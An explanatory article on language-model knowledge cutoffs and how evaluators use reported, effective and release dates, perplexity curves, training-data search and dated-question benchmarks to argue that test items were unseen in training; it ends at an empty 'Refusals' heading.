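# Knowledge cutoffs of language models and their use to show that test data was unseen in training

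## What a knowledge cutoff is and what it is used to prove

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which, according to its developer, the model's training data ends. Most people notice it when a chatbot answers a question about recent events with outdated or made-up information. Evaluators, the people who test what models can do, use the cutoff to show that a test was unseen in training. If a question and its answer first became public after the cutoff, they cannot have been in the training data, so the model must have produced a correct answer by some means other than memory.

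How much the certificate is worth depends on which date it carries, because developers attach the phrase "knowledge cutoff" to more than one.

### Training, weights and context

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large corpus. The training program compares each prediction with the real fragment and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences and tasks to turn this predictor of text into a usable assistant. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrains its V4 models on public internet text and datasets that it licenses from other companies (DeepSeek, 2026). It then trains them in an "optimization" phase on question-and-answer pairs that its research team produces, a small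 portion of which may come from user input. Post-training generally uses much less text than pretraining, but it happens later, so its material may be newer.

After the last training stage, the developer freezes the weights. *Models overview*, Anthropic's reference page for programmers who use its Claude models, states that versions with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. Conversations do not alter the weights either. If one user explains a new law to the model, the explanation has no effect on its answers to the next user, unless the developer has meanwhile trained a new version on conversations of that kind.

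A model can answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it can produce from its weights alone, or from context, which is the text in the prompt. The context includes the question and may also include a document that the user has pasted in or pages that a search tool has fetched. Fetching pages this way is called retrieval. The cutoff limits only parametric knowledge. A model whose training data ends in 2025 can summarise a court ruling from 2026 if the prompt includes the ruling.

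Test scores go wrong when the answers are already in the weights. Contamination is the presence in training data of test items, their answers, or material that gives the answers away. It happens easily, since many tests sit on public websites and people discuss them on others, and a program that gathers web text for training may pick up both. The damage is simple to work out. Suppose that a model can honestly solve a share *a* of a test's questions, that a share *c* of the questions is contaminated (and no harder or easier than the rest), and that the model gets contaminated questions right with probability *m*. Its score is then

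(1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*,

which exceeds the honest score by *c*(*m* − *a*). With *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0.2 and *m* = 1, the model scores 60% instead of 50%. Weaker models gain more. One with an honest score of 30% would rise to 44% on the same test, and the distance between the two models would shrink from 20 points to 16. The score alone does not reveal any of this, and *c* and *m* are hard to estimate from outside. Hence the appeal of a date: if every question is newer than the training data, *c* is zero and nobody has to estimate anything.

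### The dates of one model

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive Anthropic model, has at least three dates that someone might take for its cutoff. Anthropic lists two of them in the April 2026 version of the overview. The training data cutoff, the date of the newest material used in any training stage, is July 2025. The reliable knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic defines as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", is February 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also gives July 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's training data.

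A gap of five months between the two can arise because people go on writing about an event for years, so a corpus that ends in July holds much more about the previous July than about the last few weeks. But thin coverage is only one possible cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model dates only one source of training data, public information from the internet, which runs up to February 2025. It gives no dates for the others, which include non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations of users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Something among these sources, or in post-training, presumably accounts for the months between February and July. The explanation must be different for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, since Anthropic states that it trained that model on public information through July 2025, although the model's knowledge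 is most reliable only through January.

The third date is the release date. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the model's full identifier ends in 20251001, a snapshot date two weeks earlier. A release date is a poor guide to what a model knows, but it does set an upper bound on the date of its training text, because a frozen model cannot have been trained on text that did not exist when it was released.

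The reported cutoff is whatever date the developer publishes as the end of the model's knowledge or training data, so it may be any of the above. The effective cutoff is the date at which a model's knowledge of a given source or task appears to end when someone tests it. It can vary by subject and differ from any date the developer has published.

The reported cutoff causes the most trouble. Anthropic's help page lists July 2025 as the "knowledge cutoff" for Haiku 4.5, while the comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's page about a later model, lists February 2025 under "Knowledge cutoff". A note under the table explains that the column gives the reliable date, but a hurried reader may miss it. The discrepancy is more serious for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the help page, Anthropic trained the model on data up until August 2025, but the overview gives August 2025 as the reliable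 date and January 2026 as the training data cutoff. An evaluator who trusted the help page would treat five months of possible training material as unseen.

The stated cutoff for a model can also change after its release. In July 2025, Anthropic listed the knowledge cutoff for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as March 2025, which it defined as the date up to which their knowledge was most extensive and reliable. By October, the software developer Simon Willison was quoting January 2025 as the reliable date for both models.

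### What developers publish

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a single date, June 2026, for each model in the company's new generation: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. This is presumably the reliable knowledge cutoff. For the training data cutoff, Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub, which summarizes each model. But the hub's entries for Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 describe the kinds of training data without dating them (Anthropic, 2026). Some pages about individual models give both cutoffs. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, and *Claude Fable 5* lists both as January 2026 for that model.

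*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 study of how models search for research ideas, lists cutoffs for other developers' models, taken from model cards and documentation. It gives August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which now has newer successors, and January 2025 for Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights. Gao and colleagues call these dates "knowledge or training-data cutoffs", so the list mixes two kinds of date. Developers of open-weight models are not always more open about dates. DeepSeek's V4 documentation gives a release date, 24 April 2026, but no cutoff, so Gao and colleagues had to look for one in a separate legal filing. They found no published date for Qwen3.6, another open-weight model.

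| Model | Published date | What the date marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 / July 2025 | Reliable knowledge / training data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 / January 2026 | Reliable knowledge / training data |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 / June 2026 | Reliable knowledge / training data |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Presumably reliable knowledge |
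| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | "Knowledge or training-data" cutoff |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | "Knowledge or training-data" cutoff |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About May 2025 | Collection of "some" of the data |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | — |

The European Union's AI Act requires the legal filing, a summary of training content that providers of general-purpose models must publish on an official form. The form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has a field for the date evaluators want, which is the latest month in which the provider collected or obtained training data. The provider must also state whether it continues to train the model on new data after that date. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, but it excludes material the model retrieves while in use, unless the model learns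 from it. A collection date is also safe for evaluators to use, since a provider cannot collect a public document before someone has published it.

A provider that fine-tunes an existing model may report only the data it added, so a reader must also find the original model's summary and use the later of the two dates.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission rules out a work-by-work check of the training data. In a July 2026 blog survey, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found filings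 for eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He stressed that every entry is the provider's own assertion, with no outside audit and no central register.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by early August, several of them only after a long search. Its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab criticises Google for filing one document for a whole family of models, even where their training differs significantly. It also criticises Anthropic for writing that "some data was collected up to" a given date, which would be true even if the company had collected other data a year later. DeepSeek's filing, as Gao and colleagues report it, has the same defect, because it says that some of the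 data dates from no later than about May 2025. They also cite a behavioural test that puts the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July.

### The argument from dates

Written out in full, the reasoning behind the certificate is short.

1. No stage of the model's training used data later than date T.
2. The test item and its answer first became public after T.
3. The model had no retrieval while it answered.
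4. Therefore the model did not memorise the answer.

The first two premises already rule out memorisation of public text. The third rules out looking the answer up, which inflates a score just as much as remembering it. If all three hold, a correct answer can only come from reasoning, information in the prompt, or a lucky guess.

Gao and colleagues rely on this argument. They turned 200 papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, into a game of Twenty Questions. A model is given the research problem that a paper addresses and must work out the paper's central idea by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions, which a second model answers using the paper. A model trained on the paper could recall the idea instead of working it out. So they used only papers that became public after 31 August 2025, later than every reported cutoff they list, and excluded the newest models because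 those might have been trained on the papers.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they rightly used the training data cutoff, July 2025, rather than the reliable knowledge cutoff, January, because the training data could include papers published after January. The case is weakest for GPT-5.4. Its reported cutoff is August 2025 and the papers begin right after August, which leaves no margin if OpenAI's date means anything looser than the last day of the last training stage. The results are consistent with the papers being new to the models, since every model's guess at the central idea before the first question scored below 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. However, a model that had seen a paper might still fail to recall it from a bare problem statement. Models can also guess the central idea of a paper they haven't seen. When Gao and colleagues asked a strong and a weak model to list thirty candidate solutions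 for each of 100 papers, both lists contained the central idea for 24 of the papers.

Most of the dates are relevant to premise 1, but some are much stronger evidence than others. The training data cutoff is the T of the argument if it covers every stage of training. (Anthropic's definition, "the broader date range of training data used", does not quite say that it does.) A reliable knowledge cutoff does not support the premise, because the training data may extend months past it. A reported cutoff supports the premise only once the evaluator knows what it marks. An effective cutoff can count against the premise if the model turns out to know things from after its supposed T, but it cannot establish the premise, because a model that fails a hundred questions about August may still have memorised one document from August. The release date of a frozen model supports the premise even if the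 evaluator does not trust the developer's account of its data. Premise 2 depends on the history of the test item, and how material can reach a model in spite of its date is a separate subject. No cutoff has any bearing on premise 3, which depends on how the evaluator sets up the model and whether its search tools are off.

A question from April 2025 can't serve as unseen test data for Haiku 4.5, even though it is later than the model's reliable cutoff, because Anthropic trained the model on data up to July. A question from August 2025 can be used if the July date covers all of the training data. A question from November 2025 can be used even if it doesn't, as long as the evaluator uses the October snapshot.

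### Opposite bounds

Reported cutoffs cause trouble largely because they serve two audiences with opposite needs. Users want to know how far they can rely on the model's knowledge and worry that it ends earlier than reported, so a cautious developer should give them an early date. Evaluators worry that some training data is later than reported, since even one late document can expose the model to a test answer. For them, a cautious developer should give a late date that is an upper bound on all the training data.

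A correction that helps one reader can therefore mislead the other. When the reliable date for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 moved from March to January 2025, users got more cautious advice. But an evaluator who took January as the end of the training data might have accepted two more months of test material as unseen, though the models had not changed. Going by Haiku 4.5's dates, users cannot count on the model knowing about events in spring 2025, nor can evaluators assume that it doesn't.

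An evaluator who has no upper bound that seems trustworthy for the date of a model's training data can always use the model's release date. But this can exclude recent test questions that may not have been in the training data. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a training data cutoff of January 2026 and came out on 9 June, so using its release date excludes more than four months of such questions.

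## Estimating the cutoff from how well a model predicts dated text

Developers supply most of the dates discussed so far, but for some models they supply none. Researchers can also estimate a model's cutoff by measuring how well it predicts texts of known date. A model usually predicts text better when the text resembles its training data, so its predictions get worse for texts about events after training. However, the decline often starts with texts written years before the training data ends.

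### Perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how well those probabilities fit a text. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, average the negative logarithms, and exponentiate the result. For a text of *n* tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ,

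PPL = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ].

In a made-up example, a model assigns the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last token is instead the name of someone who took office after training ended, and the model assigns it a probability of only 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 8.

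*Time Machine GPT* (2024) reports the perplexity of "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" for a series of models whose training text stops at different years. The perplexity is very high for models whose text stops before the pandemic and very low for the later ones.

Most text is harder to date, because perplexity depends on style and subject as well as age. It varies even among scientific papers that appeared after a model's cutoff. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses that variation to measure how surprising a paper is. High perplexity on one document is therefore weak evidence of when the training data ended.

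### The *Dated Data* method

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by comparing versions of the same document. It defines a model's effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model predicts best. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect a version of every document for each month over several years.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the opening of each version.
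3. For each month, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results and average the rest, which gives *P*(*m*) for month *m*.
4. Rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1: *R*(*m*) = (*P*(*m*) − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).
5. Take the month where *R*(*m*) is 0 as the effective cutoff.

Step 3 is needed because a Wikipedia page is sometimes replaced for a month by something else, such as a bare redirect to another page. If 39 pages have a perplexity of 10 and one redirect has 400, the mean is 19.75. Dropping the highest and lowest results brings it back to 10. Step 4 allows unrelated models to be plotted on one chart, since their raw perplexities are not comparable.

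Here is the rest of the calculation for an imaginary model with a reported cutoff of January 2023. All the figures are invented, and the table shows only one month per year.

| Version of the pages | Average perplexity | Relative perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2019 | 12.0 | 1.00 |
| January 2020 | 11.0 | 0.50 |
| January 2021 | 10.0 | 0.00 |
| January 2022 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| January 2023 | 11.5 | 0.75 |

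The effective cutoff for these pages is January 2021, two years before the reported one. The rescaling does not move the minimum, but it hides how deep the dip is. The curve runs from 0 to 1 whether a model's perplexity varies by 0.1% or 20% over the years. Cheng and colleagues warn that the minimum is not always sharp and that the effective cutoff is better read as a spread of dates.

For the real test they built two collections. One holds monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and they scored the first 512 tokens of each version. They needed many pages because one outdated fact barely changes the perplexity of a passage that long. If a single token's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/1000, the passage's perplexity rises by only about 1.2%. The results were still stable with 100 pages and became erratic only at around 50.

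The other collection has 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. News articles are rarely revised, so each month's batch consists of new articles, and differences in subject matter add noise. The collection stops in 2020 because Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that most model builders use, later removed the newspaper's articles over copyright.

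### What the curves showed

Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, but the training data was public or at least described, so the estimates could be checked. The method did well on three families, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, whose developers trained them only on the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the perplexity of all three drops noticeably on the March 2020 versions. On the news articles, perplexity starts to rise with those from early 2020, when the Pile's last web pages were collected.

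By contrast, RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, best fits the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. FalconRW's builders excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model still has a clear dip around January 2020 because other websites republish Wikipedia articles.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training text from several corpora and searched them for copies of the test pages. They used the first 512 words of each page as the query, kept the ten best matches, and counted the single-character edits needed to turn each match into each monthly version of the page. If the number of edits to the closest version was less than 20% of the match's length, they counted the match as a copy from that month. In RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found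 were versions from before 2023. Most dated from around mid-2019, and the model's perplexity was also lowest on versions from that time.

Much of this old text comes from new web snapshots. Common Crawl dates its snapshots by when its crawler fetched the pages, which may not have changed for years. A snapshot from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. A developer who adds it to bring a model up to date therefore also adds more old text.

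The other cause is that deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a corpus, missed many copies. FalconRW contains two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers. C4, an older web corpus that went into RedPajama, has two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in white space. RedPajama's web data contains ten identical copies of a text about Adam Sandler.

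More thorough deduplication does not always make a model's knowledge newer, though. The Pile's builders deliberately included their 2020 Wikipedia three times, and Pythia has one version trained on the full Pile and another trained on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed the extra copies, so the second version lost the sharp minimum at March 2020, and its effective cutoff moved earlier because the older copies from the web now had more weight. This is the best evidence in the study that the number of copies sets the effective cutoff.

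### Newer corpora

There is still a lot of repetition to remove. *CuraWeb* (2026) found that only 41.4 billion (22%) of the 184.9 billion English documents in Common Crawl's snapshots from 2013 to 2024 were unique, even when counting only exact copies as duplicates. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of French and English models, uses an English corpus that shrank by 80% when near-copies were removed across 99 snapshots.

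Some corpus builders choose to leave duplicates in. FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that the crawler fetched in ten snapshots can appear ten times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would have left 58 million.

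*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) follows FineWeb in this restraint because FineWeb's creators had found that deduplicating across snapshots can make models worse, since the text that remains is mostly noise. *TiC-LM* (2025), which sorts a decade of web text by month, raises a problem that matters more for dates. If a builder deletes new pages that resemble old ones, an updated page with only a few changed facts may be deleted as a copy, leaving the outdated version.

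The obvious remedy is to keep only the newest copy of a document. *K2-V2* (2025) does this across 99 snapshots, and also prefers documents from curated sources to web copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also keeps the newest copy. Its developers first removed exact duplicates, which made up 67% of their filtered web documents, then grouped near-copies and kept the most recently crawled document in each group. This should help, but a page may have been crawled long after its text was written. If a website copied a Wikipedia article in 2019 and the crawler fetched that copy in 2024, this method would keep it instead of the genuine article as fetched in 2022. Two versions of a heavily edited page may also differ too much to be grouped together, in which case both stay in the data.

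Even perfect deduplication would not give Olmo 3 a single cutoff, because the sources in its main pretraining data end as much as 21 months apart. The web pages and academic PDFs run to December 2024, the mathematical web pages to September 2024, the arXiv papers to April 2023, and Wikipedia to March 2023.

### Newer models

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, ran the Wikipedia test on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. All five have training data that runs to December 2023. The curves bottomed out between September 2018 and November 2020, on average about four and a half years too early. (The original Wikipedia collection ends in April 2023, which could account for eight months of this at most.) Over thirteen models, including older ones whose dates they read off the earlier study's charts, the average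 gap was 2.7 years.

They also tried a simpler probe that doesn't need old versions of any text. They gave each model the words "In 2019 there", for example, and compared the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable. It was off by 0.85 years on average.

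| Model | Training data ends | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia | Year implied by verb tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

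van Adrichem and colleagues treat the perplexity gaps as errors, which is a little unfair, since Cheng and colleagues never set out to find the end of the training data. But the two Llama 3.2 models are a problem for the method on its own terms. They have the same stated cutoff, and their minima are eighteen months apart. In the original study, models of different sizes from one family agreed. Perhaps the newer curves are so flat that small differences decide where the lowest point falls.

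The verb-tense probe is closer on average, but too imprecise for choosing test questions. Its ten-month error is twice the gap between the two cutoffs Anthropic publishes for Claude Haiku 4.5. A version of the probe that adds a month to the prompt estimated OLMo 2 7B's cutoff as January 2029.

### Why the minimum is not the end

Perplexity tends to rise gradually on both sides of a minimum rather than jump at the cutoff. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small models on web text from one year each and tested them on every other year. Compared with a model trained on the test year itself, each model did gradually worse as the test year got further from its training year, and the decline was steeper towards the future than towards the past. A full-size model learns from many years of text, so its perplexity should be lowest near the years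 that supplied the most text. A small amount of text from just before the cutoff would barely move that minimum.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tested this kind of probe on a model whose cutoff was set in advance. Liu trained the model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then measured how well it predicted a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The history covers events year by year and was not in the training data. Because some passages are harder to predict than others, Liu divided the model's score (in bits per character, the logarithmic form of perplexity) by a modern model's score.

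The ratio rose from 0.88 for events of the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the period, with no distinct change at 1840. The rise begins earlier because the sources thin out after 1820, when the court chronicles that make up most of the Qing material stop. When Liu trained two smaller models, one with later court records added, their results began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records start.

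Liu's corpus also contained later text by accident. An audit found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the probes on the model revealed any of this. The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens would be about 3 billion tokens, far more than a set of test questions and answers, so probes that missed the four books have little chance of detecting a leaked test.

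An evaluator therefore cannot safely use the minimum as a cutoff. Anyone who took mid-2019 as the end of RedPajama's training data would accept nearly four years of text as unseen, including articles from the copy of Wikipedia in that data.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, an evaluator can search it for the test item instead of estimating the cutoff. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool from Ai2 that compares a model's output with all of the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, that data covers pretraining through post-training and contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

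The tool looks for the longest passages of the output that occur word for word in the training data. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, a program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes before or after that point, and repeats the search in the half that could contain it. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a match must not break a word, run across a full stop or line break, or lie inside a longer match.

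An evaluator can also search an index of this kind for a test question. If the question appears with its answer, the item is contaminated, whatever its date. If it doesn't, the evaluator can rule out a verbatim copy, but not a paraphrase, a translation or a solution in different words. The looser search in *Dated Data*, which tolerates edits of up to a fifth of the text, would catch some of these.

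Few developers publish their training data. Cheng and colleagues also ran their test on Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, whose training data is closed. The test put Gemma's effective cutoff for Wikipedia at roughly 2021 and the other two models' cutoffs much earlier. Cheng and colleagues put these results in an appendix because they could not check them against the data. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team could say with confidence what was in the training data only for open models.

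Those three models have downloadable weights, so anyone can compute their token probabilities. But many commercial services return only the model's answer and no probabilities for the text in the prompt. An outsider then can't use perplexity or the verb-tense probe and has to ask the model about dated events instead.

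## Estimating the cutoff by asking about dated events

The simplest question to ask a model is when its training data ended. Most models give a date, but it is usually wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) collected self-reported cutoffs from 35 models, 23 of which had a date from their developer. Six of the 23 gave the developer's date and the other 17 gave an earlier one. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023 (October in the study's table), a year before xAI's date of November 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, gave September 2021.

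### Why models misstate their own cutoff

A model has no record of its training to look up, so it produces a cutoff date the same way it produces any other text. The web pages in its training data that mention cutoffs are about older models. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so perhaps GPT-OSS-120B learned that date from text about the older model.

Developers can teach a model its correct cutoff date in post-training, but the model's answer then only repeats the cutoff they reported. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied this process with a related question, what year it is now, which they put to OLMo 2 models in ten wordings. After pretraining, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning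 data. When the researchers named a different year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, models adopted it in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tense hardly changed.

A model's self-reported cutoff may be too early even when it matches the developer's documentation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as an example. Its self-reported cutoff is October 2023, the same as OpenAI's stated cutoff, but the actual cutoff may be up to a few months later.

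Asking a model whether it knows about particular events is no more reliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' accuracy on dated facts with how often they claim to know them. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B falls to chance accuracy after the second quarter of 2021 but keeps claiming knowledge for another seven quarters. Two Qwen models are near chance throughout but claim knowledge until 2024. The strongest models know more than they claim. An evaluator therefore has to test a model with questions about the events themselves.

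### How LLMLagBench works

Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. On average, ten outlets had covered each story they selected. A DeepSeek model turned the articles into 8,415 candidate questions. The researchers checked all of them by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week.

They kept a question only if nobody could have answered it accurately before the news broke. They accepted the date of the actor Adan Canto's death but rejected the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday always falls on 5 May. They also rejected a question from April 2022 about the winner of the 2021 Grand National, because the race was already a year old.

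Each model answered every question with instructions to be brief, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. The DeepSeek model then scored each answer against a reference answer, giving 0 points for no agreement, 1 for partial agreement and 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores matched those of two human annotators well, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It marked refusals and evasive answers in a separate pass.

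This gives a long series of scores in order of date, and the task is to find where they fall. Individual scores jump about too much for the eye to be a good judge, so Pęzik and colleagues used changepoint detection. A program divides the series into segments and measures how far the scores in each segment lie from that segment's average. More breaks always improve the fit, so the program adds a fixed penalty for each break and looks for the division with the lowest total. In its simplest form,

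total = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks.

Suppose a model's average scores over eight months are 1.6, 1.4, 1.6, 1.4, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 and 0.0, and the penalty for each break is 0.5. Without a break, the average is 0.8 and the squared distances from it add up to 4.0. With a break after the fourth month, the averages are 1.5 and 0.1, and the squared distances add up to 0.08, or 0.58 with the penalty. Another break could reduce the total by at most 0.08 but would add a penalty of 0.5, so the program stops at one.

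The chosen algorithm, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), quickly finds the best division of the series by discarding breaks that cannot belong to it. Users do not have to set the number of breaks beforehand. However, this kind of method represents every series as level stretches separated by sudden steps, even if the model's knowledge fades over a year or two.

Philipp Spohn's CutoffBench, a public web tool, uses a simpler method. It tests models on sports results and financial time series, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for a single date where performance crosses a threshold. Pęzik and colleagues wanted to cover a wider range of subjects and allow for several breaks in performance.

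### What the scores showed

| Model | Date the model gives | Breaks in LLMLagBench | Developer's date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | September 2023 | June 2024 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
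| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | November 2023 | January 2024 | August 2024 |

Grok-4 comes closest to the pattern the method assumes. It averages about 1.7 points from the start of 2021 until November 2024, and its score is zero by February 2025. The two breaks are only six weeks apart, and its refusal rate rises from 6.5% to 77% over the same period. Pęzik and colleagues put its cutoff in late 2024, as xAI does.

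For GPT-OSS-120B, they found a single break in September 2023, where the average falls from 0.72 to 0.19. They say this is nearly a year before OpenAI's stated cutoff, which they give as July 2024. But OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss*, gives June 2024, and its developer page, *gpt-oss-120b*, gives 1 June, so the gap is nine months.

The break that PELT found in September 2023 probably doesn't mark a change in the training data. On the online *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, kept by Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, the model averages 0.79 for 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The scores seem to fall gradually rather than all at once, and PELT had to put the break somewhere in that decline. The model scores about twice as high on 2024 as on 2025, which suggests that it learned at least a little about 2024.

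Two breaks divide Claude Sonnet 4's scores into stretches averaging 1.25, 0.93 and 0.05. The later break, in December 2024, fits Anthropic's cutoff date of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one, in February 2023, may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, with more limited data added afterwards. They conclude from cases like this that models acquire knowledge in phases and so have several partial cutoffs.

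### The break in February 2023

PELT finds a break in February 2023 in 13 of the 35 models. These 13 models come from nine developers: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. If the explanation above were right, different developers' models should break at different times, since it is unlikely that all nine finished a stage of training data in the same month.

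The monthly scores on the leaderboard suggest instead that the questions caused the break in late February. A break there means that scores are lower from March, and scores in March 2023 were low even for models in which PELT finds no break at that point. Most of those models' scores then recover. A similar dip occurs in August 2021, when no training stage of any of the models can plausibly have ended.

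| Model | July 2021 | August 2021 | September 2021 | February 2023 | March 2023 | May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.43 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.69 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.89 |

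Each month has only about thirty questions, so a few obscure ones can lower the average. GPT-5's average hardly drops in either month, as expected if the questions are hard but the strongest models can still answer them.

Claude Sonnet 4 knows less about later years, which the hard questions in March don't fully explain. It averages 1.31 on 2022, 1.03 on 2023 and 0.88 on 2024. A corpus always covers recent events more thinly, so the scores would decline even if Anthropic had collected all the data at the same time. A change in Common Crawl could also affect several developers at once. A gradual decline plus one hard month is enough to produce a break in February 2023. Training stages may still contribute in some models, but these scores can't establish that.

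A better test would compare models on the same questions, for instance by taking a model's score for each month and subtracting the average score of all models known to cover that month. This would correct for months with harder questions while preserving any drop specific to one model.

### Refusals

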